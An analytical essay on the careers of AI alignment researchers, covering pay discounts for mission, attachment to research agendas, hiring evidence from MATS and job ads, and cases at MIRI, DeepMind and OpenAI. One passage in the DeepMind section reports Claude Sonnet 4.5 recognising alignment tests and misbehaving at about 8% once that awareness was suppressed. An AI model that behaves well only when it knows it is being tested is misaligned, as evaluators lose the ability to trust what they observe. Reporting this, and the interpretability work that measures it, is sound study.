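The method assumes that all the offers were serious and that every firm had the same opinion of the scientist. Stern asked scientists about their final-round offers, and found that the jobs they accepted resembled those they rejected. A firm that thought unusually well of a candidate might still have offered both more money and more freedom, which would make the discount look smaller than it is. The sample is also small and select, with sixty-six biologists from leading institutions.

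Williams points out that the study doesn't show why the biologists wanted to do science. Some may have loved it, while others may have accepted lower pay to build a publication record that would get them a better job later. An alignment researcher who loves the work has more to lose by leaving, while a publication record that outsiders respect reduces that loss by improving the researcher's job prospects elsewhere.

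### How much scientists differ

Stern's estimate is an average, and scientists vary in how much they value publishing. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, asked more than 1,900 science and engineering doctoral candidates about hypothetical jobs that did or didn't allow publication. The median candidate wanted 18% more pay to give up publishing, and 24% put no value on publishing, according to Harvard Business Review's *Scientists Require Higher Pay If They're Not Allowed to Publish* (2015). Some refused to give it up for almost any amount of extra pay. Among those most likely to go into industrial research, over a third would have given it up for no extra pay.

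This variation makes pay gaps hard to interpret. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, an earlier paper on 1,400 junior life scientists, distinguish the premium an individual requires from the compensating difference that emerges in the market. Suppose that among ten equally able scientists, three would give up publishing without extra pay, three would want 10% more, three would want 30% more, and one would always refuse. A firm that forbids publishing and needs three people can pay the ordinary wage. If it needs six and pays them all the same, it has to add 10%. In the first case, wage records would show no compensating difference, even though seven of the ten care about publishing.

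An agenda that needs only a few researchers can recruit the people who like it most. It might pay them only slightly less than the market rate, even though most would have accepted far less. Nobody would discover how attached these researchers were to the agenda until their employer tried to move them to other work.

The reasons for the attachment also matter. Candidates who cared more about recognition from other scientists, or about contributing to society, wanted more money to give up publishing. *The Price of Silence* suggests that scientists who publish mainly for recognition might accept patents instead if their peers came to admire patents. Similarly, an alignment researcher who wants the respect of colleagues might willingly change agendas once those colleagues had, but one who is convinced that the old agenda works would not.

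Candidates who rated their own ability highly wanted a larger premium to give up publishing, but they also wanted more pay than other candidates when a job allowed publishing. So an employer who offers attractive work shouldn't expect to hire the best people cheaply, only for less than they would want for dull work.

### A controlled test of social purpose

People don't always act the way they say they would in surveys. Burbano tested real decisions by recruiting workers for short jobs on two online marketplaces and telling a random subset of them about the employer's social responsibility. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment.

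On Amazon Mechanical Turk, where most tasks take a few minutes and rarely pay more than a dollar, the message only slightly reduced the average pay that workers required. The best performers, who otherwise wanted more than other workers, responded more strongly and gave up that extra pay. On Elance, where freelancers bid for jobs typically worth hundreds of dollars, the message lowered bids by 44% on average.

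Because Burbano assigned the message at random, differences in ability can't explain these results. But the results may have little to do with altruism. Survey answers from the Mechanical Turk workers suggested they took the message as a sign the employer was trustworthy and would treat them fairly. Even a selfish freelancer would charge less if she expected to be paid without an argument. A researcher who has already worked somewhere for five years knows how it treats her, so that part of the effect should be small for her.

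The 44% also applies to a single freelance job lasting a few hours, whereas a researcher who accepts 44% less may have to live on the lower pay for years.

Burbano distinguishes between meaning from the task itself and meaning from the organization. Her experiments concern the second kind, since the message described the employer and the task stayed the same. They show that some workers will accept less pay to work for a good employer, but that preference would give them no reason to resist a change of agenda within the organization.

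### What happens when the mission changes

Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), modelled workers who care whether a project succeeds because they share its mission. Examples include doctors committed to saving lives and researchers committed to advancing knowledge. The employer can't observe how hard someone works, so it pays a bonus for success on top of a basic wage. Let a success be worth π to the employer and θ to the worker, apart from the bonus b. If all amounts are in millions of dollars and a chance of success e costs the worker e²/2 in effort, she chooses

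e = b + θ.

Unless she has a good outside offer, the employer does best with a bonus of

b = (π − θ)/2,

or with no bonus if she cares about success more than it does. The more she cares, the less it needs to pay her.

In a hypothetical example, a success is worth $600,000 to the employer. The researcher values success on her present agenda at $300,000 and success on a new one at nothing. The table shows the employer's expected gain after subtracting the bonus but not the basic wage.

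| | Bonus for success | Chance of success | Employer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Present agenda** | $150,000 | 45% | $202,500 |
| **New agenda, old bonus** | $150,000 | 15% | $67,500 |
| **New agenda, new bonus** | $300,000 | 30% | $90,000 |

While the mission suits her, the employer pays a smaller bonus and she works harder. If it moves her to the new agenda, it loses both advantages. Even after it doubles the bonus, its expected gain is less than half of what it was. The new agenda would have to be worth considerably more than $600,000 to justify the move.

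Good outside offers make redirection more expensive. Suppose the researcher could get a job elsewhere worth $125,000 more to her than the basic wage, after allowing for the effort. To keep her, the employer must make *b* + θ equal to √(2 × 0.125), which is 0.5. A bonus of $200,000 is enough on her present agenda, but she needs $500,000 on the new one, because the employer has to replace in cash all the satisfaction she has lost. The chance of success is 50% either way, so the employer's expected gain drops from $200,000 to $50,000.

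Besley and Ghatak accept that a good match between workers' missions and their organization's, though it raises productivity, also leads to conservatism and can make the organization harder to change. Politicians can demotivate a public agency's staff by imposing a new policy on people who joined to carry out the old one. Besley and Ghatak see this as a reason to have many organizations with different missions, so that people can work where they fit. If another group still pursues the old agenda, the researcher can join it, and her first employer can hire someone who prefers the new agenda.

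In the model, the worker gets satisfaction only if the project succeeds, so she would have no reason to cling to an agenda she knew was hopeless. But she might be slow to believe it was hopeless.

Stern also found that, among each biologist's offers, jobs that gave more freedom to choose projects tended to pay less. Williams describes a model by Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein that uses his results. In the model, a company must pay scientists extra to give up control of their work, and in return it can stop them from pursuing questions that interest them but don't advance the project.

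Williams gives the example of a drug that will be worth $10 billion if a project gets through ten stages. If each stage has an even chance of success, the project is worth less than $10 million at the start of the first stage and $5 billion at the start of the last, before costs. An extra million dollars in pay is therefore a serious expense early on but trivial by the last stage. This gives an employer good reason to offer researchers freedom instead of higher pay while an agenda is young. When the employer later wants to direct their work, it may have staff who joined because of that freedom.

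### Salary and unvested equity

Frontier labs may pay in equity as well as salary. Equity usually vests over several years, and anyone who leaves early loses the unvested part, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic. Pay comparisons have to count equity separately from salary because it gives researchers a reason to stay with an employer, whichever agenda they work on there.

In another invented example, a researcher at a frontier lab has a salary of $400,000 and shares worth $600,000 that vest evenly over the next three years. She values work on her current agenda at $150,000 a year and work on the lab's evaluation team at $30,000. A nonprofit that pursues her agenda offers her a salary of $300,000 and no equity.

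| Yearly value to her | While shares are vesting | After they have all vested |
|---|---|---|
| **Stays at the lab on her agenda** | $750,000 | $550,000 |
| **Stays at the lab, joins evaluations** | $630,000 | $430,000 |
| **Takes her agenda to the nonprofit** | $450,000 | $450,000 |

If the lab closes the agenda while her shares are vesting, she joins the evaluation team, but if it does so three years later, she leaves for the nonprofit. In both cases she likes the agenda just as much, and moving to evaluations costs her $120,000 a year. Only the cost of leaving the organization changes, falling from $300,000 to $100,000. An observer who saw her give up the agenda in the first case might wrongly conclude that she had never cared about it.

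Unvested equity could therefore make researchers easier to move to other work, provided they can keep their jobs. If closing the agenda means losing their jobs, they lose their unvested shares too, which gives them a reason to defend the agenda. A guaranteed post on another team would remove that reason, and so would letting their shares continue to vest after they leave.

If she leaves, she keeps her vested shares, so they don't add to the cost of leaving, but they give her a financial interest in the company's value even after she has gone. A private company's shares can be hard to sell, so $600,000 on paper may be worth much less to someone who needs the money now.

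### Attachment to one agenda or to reducing AI risk

How much a researcher loses by being moved to another agenda depends on why she accepted lower pay. Suppose two researchers each gave up $100,000 a year to join an interpretability team. One wants to reduce the risk from AI and would be equally happy on any agenda that did so. The other wants to understand neural networks. If their employer moves both to evaluations, the first still gets what she gave up the money for. The second no longer does, though she still earns $100,000 less than she could elsewhere, so the move is in effect a cut in her compensation.

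The first researcher may still object if she thinks evaluations reduce risk less than interpretability does. Because that objection would depend on her view of the evidence, new evidence could change her mind, but wouldn't make the second researcher enjoy evaluations.

Alex Turner moved from theory to experiments and stayed in alignment, which suggests that he wasn't attached to one kind of work. Abram Demski went back to his research without new funding after his team closed, which looks more like attachment to a particular agenda, although he may also have thought it was the best way to reduce risk.

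Stern's study comes closest to measuring attachment to particular projects, because one of his three features was whether a biologist could continue her earlier research. Scientists who continue familiar work should be more productive at first, so if employers paid them less for it, attachment would be a likely reason. But the 20% pay discount that Williams reports is for working at science-oriented firms, not for continuing earlier projects.

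None of these studies examined which kind of attachment alignment researchers had. A survey adapting Sauermann and Roach's method could have each researcher state the lowest salary she would accept in three jobs with similar colleagues and hours: one on her present agenda, one on another alignment agenda, and one in ordinary software. If she answered $200,000, $230,000 and $300,000, she would be giving up $70,000 a year to work on alignment at all and a further $30,000 for her own agenda. Some of the $30,000 might be compensation for retraining, so the survey should also include a job on the other agenda after she had learned it. Her answers would be hypothetical, so actual offers from two alignment groups to the same person would be better evidence, if enough people would share them.

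### Who can afford the lower salary

Low pay discourages people who care little about the mission from applying, so an employer might see it as a useful test of commitment, but it also excludes committed people who can't afford to take the job. Suppose a nonprofit pays $80,000 for work that two researchers each value at $60,000 a year on top of the salary, and both could earn $130,000 at a software company. The nonprofit job is worth more to both of them, at $140,000. One has no dependants and accepts, while the other needs $100,000 to support her family and has to refuse. The nonprofit could easily mistake her refusal for a lack of conviction.

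This selection may also affect how freely staff can disagree with their employer. People with family money or a well-paid partner can afford to resign over a bad agenda, so a group that recruits many of them might be unusually independent. A researcher who takes the job without that support saves less each year than she would at the software company. If she later loses faith in the agenda, she may not have enough money to live on while she retrains.

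## Hiring interviews and job advertisements for alignment skills

A researcher who gives up her agenda needs less retraining, or none, if another employer already wants her skills. Job advertisements give some idea of which employers might, although they describe the person a group hopes to find, who may differ from the person it hires. Hiring managers' accounts help show how groups choose.

### What each agenda teaches and who else wants it

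The table compares five agendas using advertisements from late 2025 and 2026. Oversight researchers look for ways to supervise AI systems on work that people find hard to check. Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that some researchers use to study the structure inside neural networks.

| Agenda | Core skills | Adjacent agendas | Employers outside alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
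| **Interpretability engineering** | Training and running models at scale, building research tools | Evaluations, experiments in singular learning theory | Companies that train or run language models |
| **Model evaluations** | Designing tests, measuring how agents behave | Training methods, interpretability | Companies that build AI agents |
| **Oversight and training methods** | Designing training data, tasks and feedback | Evaluations | Companies that build AI agents or train language models |
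| **Singular learning theory** | Proving theorems, statistical sampling, large experiments | Interpretability, other mathematical theories of learning | Universities, companies that need statisticians or machine-learning engineers |
| **Agent foundations** | Turning vague ideas into definitions, proving theorems | The theoretical side of singular learning theory, other formal work on AI safety | University mathematics departments, companies that hire for general mathematical ability |

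Anthropic tells applicants for its interpretability post that the job needs infrastructure skills similar to those used for a production language model, and that applicants don't need research experience. The team trains special models to separate a network's overlapping concepts, and this is much like training the language model itself. Goodfire (2025), an interpretability company, listed distributed computing and developer tools among the skills it wanted in fellows. An engineer with these skills could apply to almost any company that runs large models.

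Anthropic's advertisement may make the skills sound more transferable than they are, because Anthropic wrote it to attract production engineers to interpretability. Moving from interpretability to production engineering could be harder. Anthropic's interpretability engineers look for large bottlenecks and don't pursue the last 0.1% of performance, which a team serving millions of customers may care about a great deal.

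Evaluations and training methods overlap so much that one team may work on both. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* describes a team that measures agents' behaviour and turns real failures into training that should prevent similar ones. Polymath's *Member of Technical Staff* describes a similar job, which combines evaluating agents on long tasks, training them further and designing the simulated environments they learn in. But Polymath works with leading labs to make agents more capable. Someone who entered the field to reduce the risk from AI might value that job at much less than its salary, and she would then have more to lose by leaving her present agenda than her skills suggest.

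People on the same agenda can also have very different prospects outside it. Timaeus (2026), a group of about 20 that applies singular learning theory to alignment, advertised for three kinds of scientist. The experimentalist would run experiments on models with more than 10 billion parameters, and experience in evaluations or interpretability would be an advantage. The theorist would prove theorems, and the computational statistician would improve methods for estimating a network's properties from random samples. If Timaeus closed, the experimentalist could probably join an interpretability team within weeks, while the theorist would look for much the same jobs as an agent-foundations researcher.

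Some employers have advertised jobs for theorists. The Alignment Research Center invites mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists to apply through its *Researcher (expression of interest)*, whether or not they have worked on alignment. LawZero's *Mathematical Scientist for AI Safety Research* is for a theorist who would help design AI systems with probabilistic guarantees of safety. The person hired for PrincInt's *Research Scientist* (2026) would build mathematical models of how AI systems learn from data. A theorist who wanted a university post could have considered the University of Pennsylvania's *Postdoctoral Researcher in the Mathematical Foundations of AI*, which focuses on alignment.

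The market is smaller than a list of five or six employers suggests. The Alignment Research Center had four permanent staff and paused hiring in April 2025. Timaeus was looking for three research scientists across all its profiles. Some theory jobs also require skills that an agent-foundations researcher may lack. Simplex's *Research Scientist* calls for both rigorous mathematics and hands-on work on real models. Some years ago, Kosoy advertised a position on the learning-theoretic agenda that required a record of original theorems and favoured people who knew learning theory or computational complexity.

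Dovetail (2026), an agent-foundations group, described its work as purely mathematical, with no machine learning. It offered ten-week fellowships to people ready for graduate-level mathematics and required no other essential knowledge, because in its view nobody is yet an expert in agent foundations. New people took roughly six weeks to learn enough of the concepts to see how they related to the research problems. A beginner may therefore need little knowledge specific to the agenda. A researcher who has spent ten years choosing definitions and discarding bad ones presumably has much more of it, and may struggle to show it to outsiders. Dovetail reported that the main external results of an earlier fellowship were posts on the web forum LessWrong and a website.

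### Putting a number on distance

MATS (2026), a fellowship programme that places new AI safety researchers with mentors, used an explicit discount for distance when it chose fellows for summer 2026. On its empirical track, each applicant's score was

score = 0.50 × *m* × R + 0.35 × T + 0.15 × S,

where R is research skill, T is technical skill and S is soft skills. The multiplier *m* was 1 if the applicant's experience directly matched the work they applied for, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant. Technical skill was half machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics.

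Suppose an interpretability engineer and an agent-foundations mathematician both apply to work on evaluations. Both score 80 for research and 70 for soft skills. The engineer scores 85 for machine learning, 90 for software and 50 for mathematics. The mathematician scores 30, 30 and 95 in the same areas. If MATS treats interpretability as adjacent to evaluations and agent foundations as distant, their scores are as follows.

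| | Research skill after the discount | Technical skill | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Interpretability engineer** | 68 | 79.5 | 72.3 |
| **Mathematician** | 48 | 43 | 49.6 |

The discount for distance accounts for 10 of the 23 points between them, and the low weight on mathematics accounts for the other 13. As in Lazear's skill-weights model, the mathematician loses because this employer gives little weight to her strongest skill.

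MATS set these weights using its own judgement about whom to shortlist, not data on what people produced after changing agenda. The mathematician could also have applied to a separate theory track. Still, the formula shows that one important gatekeeper gives experience from another agenda less weight than experience from the same agenda, but well over half as much.

### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

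In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 researchers, leaders, funders and other figures in AI safety for MATS. The interviewers described three types of researcher. Iterators, with Ethan Perez as the main example, run experiments quickly, usually on an agenda someone else has set. Connectors, such as Alex Turner and Evan Hubinger, join theory to experiment and start new agendas. Amplifiers understand the research but contribute most by managing people and projects.

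Interviewees at frontier labs most wanted experienced iterators, because their safety teams had more experiments planned than people to run them. Small organizations wanted iterators too, and organizations with 10 to 30 staff needed amplifiers even more. Funders of independent researchers preferred proposals on a few established directions to many new agendas. Hardly anyone wanted another connector, since most small groups had formed around a founder who already had plenty of ideas.

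Connectors differ from pure theorists in that most can design and run experiments, according to yams and colleagues. They saw few openings for theoretical research that didn't build on current AI methods, a category that would include much of agent foundations.

Iterators can also prove their ability more easily. An employer can look at their papers and code or give them a timed programming test, whereas most interviewees thought recognizing a good connector took weeks of conversation with several experts. Even a famous connector might not suit a group whose leaders disagreed with his ideas. Iterators from outside AI safety still needed training, which could take six months or more.

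Some of the interview findings bear on whether people hold on to agendas for too long. yams and colleagues thought connectors were more prone to anchoring, or staying too close to a starting idea, and noted that many had theories of AI risk that no experiment could yet test. Several interviewees found that people with a strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise. If so, a connector might defend a failing agenda even after receiving a good job offer. But people who start agendas usually believe in them strongly, and a manager who already has an agenda may see any firm disagreement as a failure to compromise.

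One reader objected that asking existing organizations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Connectors can also found new groups, and vacancy counts don't include that option. MATS says that about 10% of its alumni have co-founded organizations, including Apollo Research and Timaeus. These founders needed funders who believed in their new idea, and such funders may be hard to find just after an old idea has failed.

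### The shortage of supervisors

MATS held another 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. It found that technical groups still strongly preferred iterators but had too few senior researchers to supervise them. A group might have the money to hire five juniors but nobody with time to guide them. Many groups therefore waited for people who could choose their own problems and contribute immediately. So an iterator who needs close guidance may get no offers even while managers complain that they can't find enough iterators.

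The vacancies fit this account only loosely. On 17 June 2026, *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) found 69 open roles at eight AI safety organizations. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. Those titles included director and chief of staff, so the 46% figure doesn't measure demand for senior researchers. Just 11 roles stated a minimum length of experience, and the median minimum was four years.

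Because a bad hire would use up scarce supervision, managers relied mainly on their own or a trusted colleague's experience of working with a candidate. They gave this more weight than credentials, interviews or even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, since professors tend to call all their students brilliant.

A researcher's reputation can be as specific to her agenda as her skills. If she has worked only with people who share her agenda, only they can vouch for her, and they may be applying for the same jobs when the agenda ends. Suppose she applies to six groups and has a 15% chance at each. If the groups decide independently, her chance of at least one offer is 1 − 0.85⁶, or 62%. If all six ask the same former colleague and follow his advice, it could be as low as 15%. An occasional project with another team would give her a second referee, even if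 it taught her nothing new.

MATS chose whom to interview and reported its impressions without counting how many people gave each answer. It also runs a fellowship, so it stands to benefit from the finding that fellowships help employers judge people. Still, some interviewees criticized the existing three-month format as too short to tell an independent researcher from one who needs close supervision, while others wanted four-week trials so they could see more candidates.

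Other evidence for a shortage of supervisors is mixed. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* reports that research managers are hard to find, but it draws on a conversation with Ryan Kidd, who helped direct both MATS studies. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, surveyed leaders separately. Those leaders found chiefs of staff and people with policy experience among the hardest to hire, which suggests a need for organizers but not specifically for research supervisors.

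The needs of a single team can also change quickly. In a comment on the 2024 study, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that managers were its most important hire. According to an Anthropic advertisement, by January 2026 the same team had no openings for research managers but was still hiring engineers and scientists. The team may have filled the posts or promoted its own staff.

Management could be a good outside option for someone leaving an agenda because much of the skill carries over to any team. But long research experience may not be enough. 80,000 Hours argues that a good research manager needn't be a great researcher and that project managers and executive coaches can do the job well. A specialist who has always worked alone would be competing with those managers and coaches.

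### Frontier labs as an outside option

Frontier labs hire more people than the small theory groups, so researchers may look there first when an agenda ends. Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, counted the AI safety and security postings on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. Six AI companies accounted for 645 of them, including 253 from Anthropic. The job board gives each posting one or more labels for the main skills it requires.

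| Main skill required | Share of the 645 company posts | Share of 215 posts at the UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| **Information security** | 48.7% | not reported |
| **Software engineering** | 39.2% | 33% |
| **Research** | 37.1% | 54.4% |
| **Research and software engineering** | 17.2% | 20.9% |

More than half of the companies' job advertisements didn't list research as a main skill. This favours interpretability engineers over mathematicians, and security engineers over both. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put more weight on research, so someone who leaves a frontier lab's agenda doesn't necessarily have to apply to another lab.

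The figures are a three-year total and don't show how many posts were open at any moment in 2026. They also exclude jobs that companies filled without advertising, and an advertisement may have led to several hires or none. The labels are too broad to distinguish interpretability from evaluations, let alone agent foundations.

Many of the jobs may not be open to outsiders in practice. Interviewees told MATS that frontier labs separate safety research from implementation, the work of building safety measures into products. For example, an implementation engineer has to reduce a model's harmful answers without making it worse at coding or following instructions. Labs mostly fill implementation posts with their own engineers, who already know the company's systems. Outsiders have a better chance of a research post, particularly if they have a speciality such as evaluating language models. Limits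 on staff numbers also stopped some large organizations from hiring people they could have supervised.

Two interpretability engineers with the same skills could therefore have quite different outside options. If a frontier lab closes its interpretability team, an engineer there might move into an implementation role and stay at the lab. An engineer at a nonprofit would first have to pass the lab's hiring process to get the same role.

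Fellowships are the main way in for outsiders. Anthropic reports that more than 40% of its first group of Fellows joined the company full-time. It had selected these fellows and watched them work, so the figure is weak evidence of a stranger's chances of being hired. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. That figure includes people at nonprofits and other employers as well as labs, whether or not they changed their research agenda.

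Getting onto a fellowship is itself hard. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and around 120 received offers. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 32 credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Only 123 people answered, and those with good news were probably more likely to reply. Still, their answers are consistent with the hiring managers' view that being known matters as well as ability.

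In the winter of 2023–24, according to MATS, mentors of an earlier group of 56 scholars thought that 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference but only 41% could get a job offer from a lab's safety team. If these predictions were right, at least a third of this carefully chosen group could publish at that level but not get such an offer.

A researcher deciding whether to leave her agenda has to allow for her chance of getting another job. Suppose she values her present position at $250,000 a year, a lab job at $300,000 and the best job she is sure of getting at $180,000. If a lab has already made her an offer, she should take it. If she has only a 41% chance of an offer, her alternative is worth 0.41 × $300,000 + 0.59 × $180,000, or about $229,000, and losing her agenda would cost her about $21,000 a year on average. She could look for an offer before giving notice, but not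 if the agenda closes without warning.

### Whether empirical skills will keep their value

The evidence so far shows more demand for people who run experiments than for people who prove theorems. Many of the managers MATS interviewed expected this to change as AI systems do more of the work. Most of the technical organizations thought connectors would become more valuable within two years. Organizations also expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people for technical work and more people with research taste, meaning the ability to choose promising problems and plan sensible research on them.

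Some of this had already happened by the time of the interviews. Teams at frontier labs reported that their working processes had "completely changed" in three years, and they were moving towards agents that could build a whole software feature unaided. Timaeus wrote in 2026 that AI assistants were already central to its research, running experiments, writing code and producing theoretical calculations. Its main difficulty was now checking and directing their work. It compared this to supervising graduate students and preferred candidates with that experience.

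Automation may make engineering experience more valuable. Interviewees told MATS that senior engineers used AI tools far more effectively than juniors because they noticed and corrected badly designed code. Juniors often accepted such code, and someone later had to rewrite it. Timaeus likewise expected engineering to matter more as it automated its research. An experienced interpretability engineer might therefore keep her advantage even if a newcomer with the same training could not get started.

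This finding rests on managers' impressions, and better tools could soon catch the mistakes that juniors miss. The forecast about connectors is no more certain. In 2024, MATS's interviewees disagreed about which skills the field would need in future. When a reader asked John Teichman, who wrote the 2025 study, how well the earlier one had held up, he replied that he hadn't formally checked but thought it had been roughly right. Managers may also want more connectors in principle without creating jobs for them.

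A rise in the value of connectors doesn't necessarily help mathematicians either. Timaeus already uses AI for theoretical calculations and welcomes experience with formal proof-checking software. If machines take over proofs as well as experiments, an agent-foundations researcher will depend on her skill at deciding what to prove. Dovetail describes many of its ideas as "pre-mathematical" because someone first has to turn them into precise definitions. A researcher who is good at that might do well, but one whose strength is completing other people's proofs would be in the same position as a junior programmer.

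Automation could make people more or less attached to their agendas, depending on what kind of judgement it makes more valuable. Suppose an interpretability engineer's ability to write and run code is worth $200,000 a year to any employer, and her judgement about which experiments to try is worth $60,000 inside her agenda and $20,000 outside it. She would lose $40,000 a year by leaving. If AI halves the value of her coding and doubles the value of her judgement, her pay falls from $260,000 to $220,000 inside the agenda and from $220,000 to $140,000 outside it, so she would lose $80,000 by leaving. If her judgement were equally useful everywhere, as the ability to spot badly designed code might be, she would lose nothing by leaving, before or after the change.

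The careers that yams and colleagues describe give some hope that judgement carries over between empirical agendas. They credit Perez with major contributions to a wide range of projects and say he developed his research taste by running many experiments. But he is an exceptional case, and they think connectors learn to reason about AI safety only by spending a long time doing it.

The forecast that employers will need fewer junior technical staff also matters to a theorist who is thinking of retraining as an experimentalist. If it comes true within two years, she may not have time to make up for the research she loses while learning.

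## Case reports of alignment researchers whose agenda ended

The hiring evidence suggests that experimentalists should find it easier than theorists to give up an agenda. Between 2024 and 2026, three groups of alignment researchers publicly faced a similar choice. MIRI stopped funding its mathematicians' agenda, a team at Google DeepMind became disappointed with its main method, and many of OpenAI's long-term safety staff concluded that the company was losing interest in their work.

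### The agent-foundations team after MIRI

MIRI announced in its newsletter that its agent-foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June 2024. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a new focus, or hosting it as an independent group funded by donations made specifically for it, but decided against both.

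When MIRI (2024) posted the newsletter on LessWrong, one reader asked how the researchers were going to eat. Another commenter reported that a new organization, the Agent Foundations Field Network, had applied for a grant on behalf of several former members and received only "relatively small amounts". A commenter from MIRI explained that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he thought it was good that the work existed.

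By 8 August, Demski had been without a job for over a month and had no funding. He had spent much of his research time that year on MIRI's decision and then on applying for grants and jobs, so the closure reduced his research output even though he kept the same agenda. Several people inside and outside MIRI told him he would do better to continue than to switch. He took their advice and opened a Patreon account, where readers could pay him directly.

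In his January 2026 *Understanding Trust project update*, Demski reported that grants and donations had covered his research for 2025 and 2026. He obtained the 2025 money during that year, so he may have gone six months or more without regular pay. He had published two papers on trust between agents and mentored four people. He had also written up some ideas closer to machine learning and found someone to try testing them in experiments. He had begun looking for money for 2027.

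Garrabrant and another former member, Sam Eisenstat, also continued. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* lists a paper they wrote with other researchers and a theory of concepts by Eisenstat. It is less clear who paid them during this period. In his September 2026 lecture *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, Eisenstat presented a theorem about when two different models of the same data must contain roughly matching hidden variables. He was trying to explain why different neural networks seem to learn similar concepts, an observation from interpretability research. His mathematics had therefore moved closer to a neighbouring agenda without his having to leave his own.

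In 2026 all three became colleagues again at Resolution, a new nonprofit founded by researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute. Resolution had listed agent foundations among its areas of interest. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen named the three alongside himself and Kaarel Hänni, and wrote that the team would continue research in the spirit of the one at MIRI.

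Resolution can also afford to pay them. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reported in July that the philanthropy Coefficient Giving had promised Resolution $160 million. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of this depends on its hiring and need for computing power. Coefficient Giving is its only funder so far, and Resolution pays well above nonprofit norms. The three researchers thus ended up with an employer that pays well for their agenda, but they couldn't have counted on that in August 2024.

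Gillen largely shares the view that led MIRI's leaders to stop. He thinks the team's work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he ranks efforts to delay superintelligence above technical safety research. He still sees value in adding to the knowledge that alignment will need, and he wants curiosity to be part of the team's motivation. He worried that Resolution's plans to automate research might speed up AI development in general, although he guessed that Resolution would avoid this. He accepted an employer he had doubts about to work on this agenda, which suggests that he is strongly attached to it. His colleagues may have had other reasons.

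### DeepMind's interpretability team and sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its research focus while staying at the company. For much of 2024 it had studied sparse autoencoders, which try to rewrite a network's activity as a combination of a few parts chosen from a very large set. Researchers hoped each part would stand for one concept, which would undo the superposition that makes single neurons hard to interpret.

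At first, Nanda's team measured how accurately an autoencoder could reproduce a network's activity with few parts. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024. He then began asking what the method could be used for.

One test was to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised by tricks the detector hadn't seen. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared autoencoders with a much simpler tool called a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activity at one point in the network, with weights learned from labelled examples. They expected a detector built from a few readable parts to do better on unfamiliar tricks, because it would have less opportunity to rely on accidental features of the training examples.

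The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar tricks. A detector using one part of the autoencoder couldn't fit the training examples. A detector using about 20 parts could, but it was clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar tricks. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders did help the team find misleading patterns in its own data.

In March 2025 the team gave autoencoder research lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own result alone wouldn't have prompted the change, and that similar disappointments elsewhere had also influenced them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported one of these. Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both studies, so the two results were not fully independent.

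By December the team had also given up its larger aim of completely reverse-engineering a network. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that the team's skills carry over well to other safety work, such as changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, investigating one puzzling behaviour in depth, and designing experiments that can rule out rival explanations.

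Such skills can be useful without a full explanation of the network. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests, partly because it could tell they were tests. Interpretability researchers compared the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts and subtracted the difference, which weakened its awareness of being tested, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

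The DeepMind team's expertise in improving autoencoders lost most of its value. Google DeepMind admits to "significant tactical errors" in that research, though the team still uses autoencoders to look for unexpected things. The researchers could give up much of a year's work without having to find new jobs.

The team now chooses problems that suit its existing skills. This is efficient, but it is also what researchers would do if they wanted to protect the value of those skills. But the team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including rewording the prompt, which requires no knowledge of a network's internals. A group trying to make itself hard to replace would be unlikely to give that advice.

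### OpenAI's long-term safety staff

Researchers left OpenAI although nobody had shown that their agenda had failed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from its governance staff in April 2024, told Goldman for *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that about 30 people had been working on the long-term risks of very capable AI and that about 16 remained by August. These are his estimates, and OpenAI hasn't published its own count.

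Those who left included Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the "superalignment" team, created to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI dissolved the team after they resigned. Leike complained that it had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. Kokotajlo described the later departures as "people sort of individually giving up", meaning giving up on OpenAI, though he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons.

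At least three former employees found work at other organizations concerned with AI safety. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists Jeff Wu at Anthropic and William Saunders at METR. Wu and Saunders co-wrote that review of interpretability, so they had kept some connection with alignment research, although one paper doesn't show what their daily work was. Todor Markov was also at Anthropic by April 2025.

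Some of the people who stayed at OpenAI after the superalignment team closed apparently kept their agenda. Kokotajlo told Goldman that former superalignment staff had moved to other teams at the company where they could work on similar projects.

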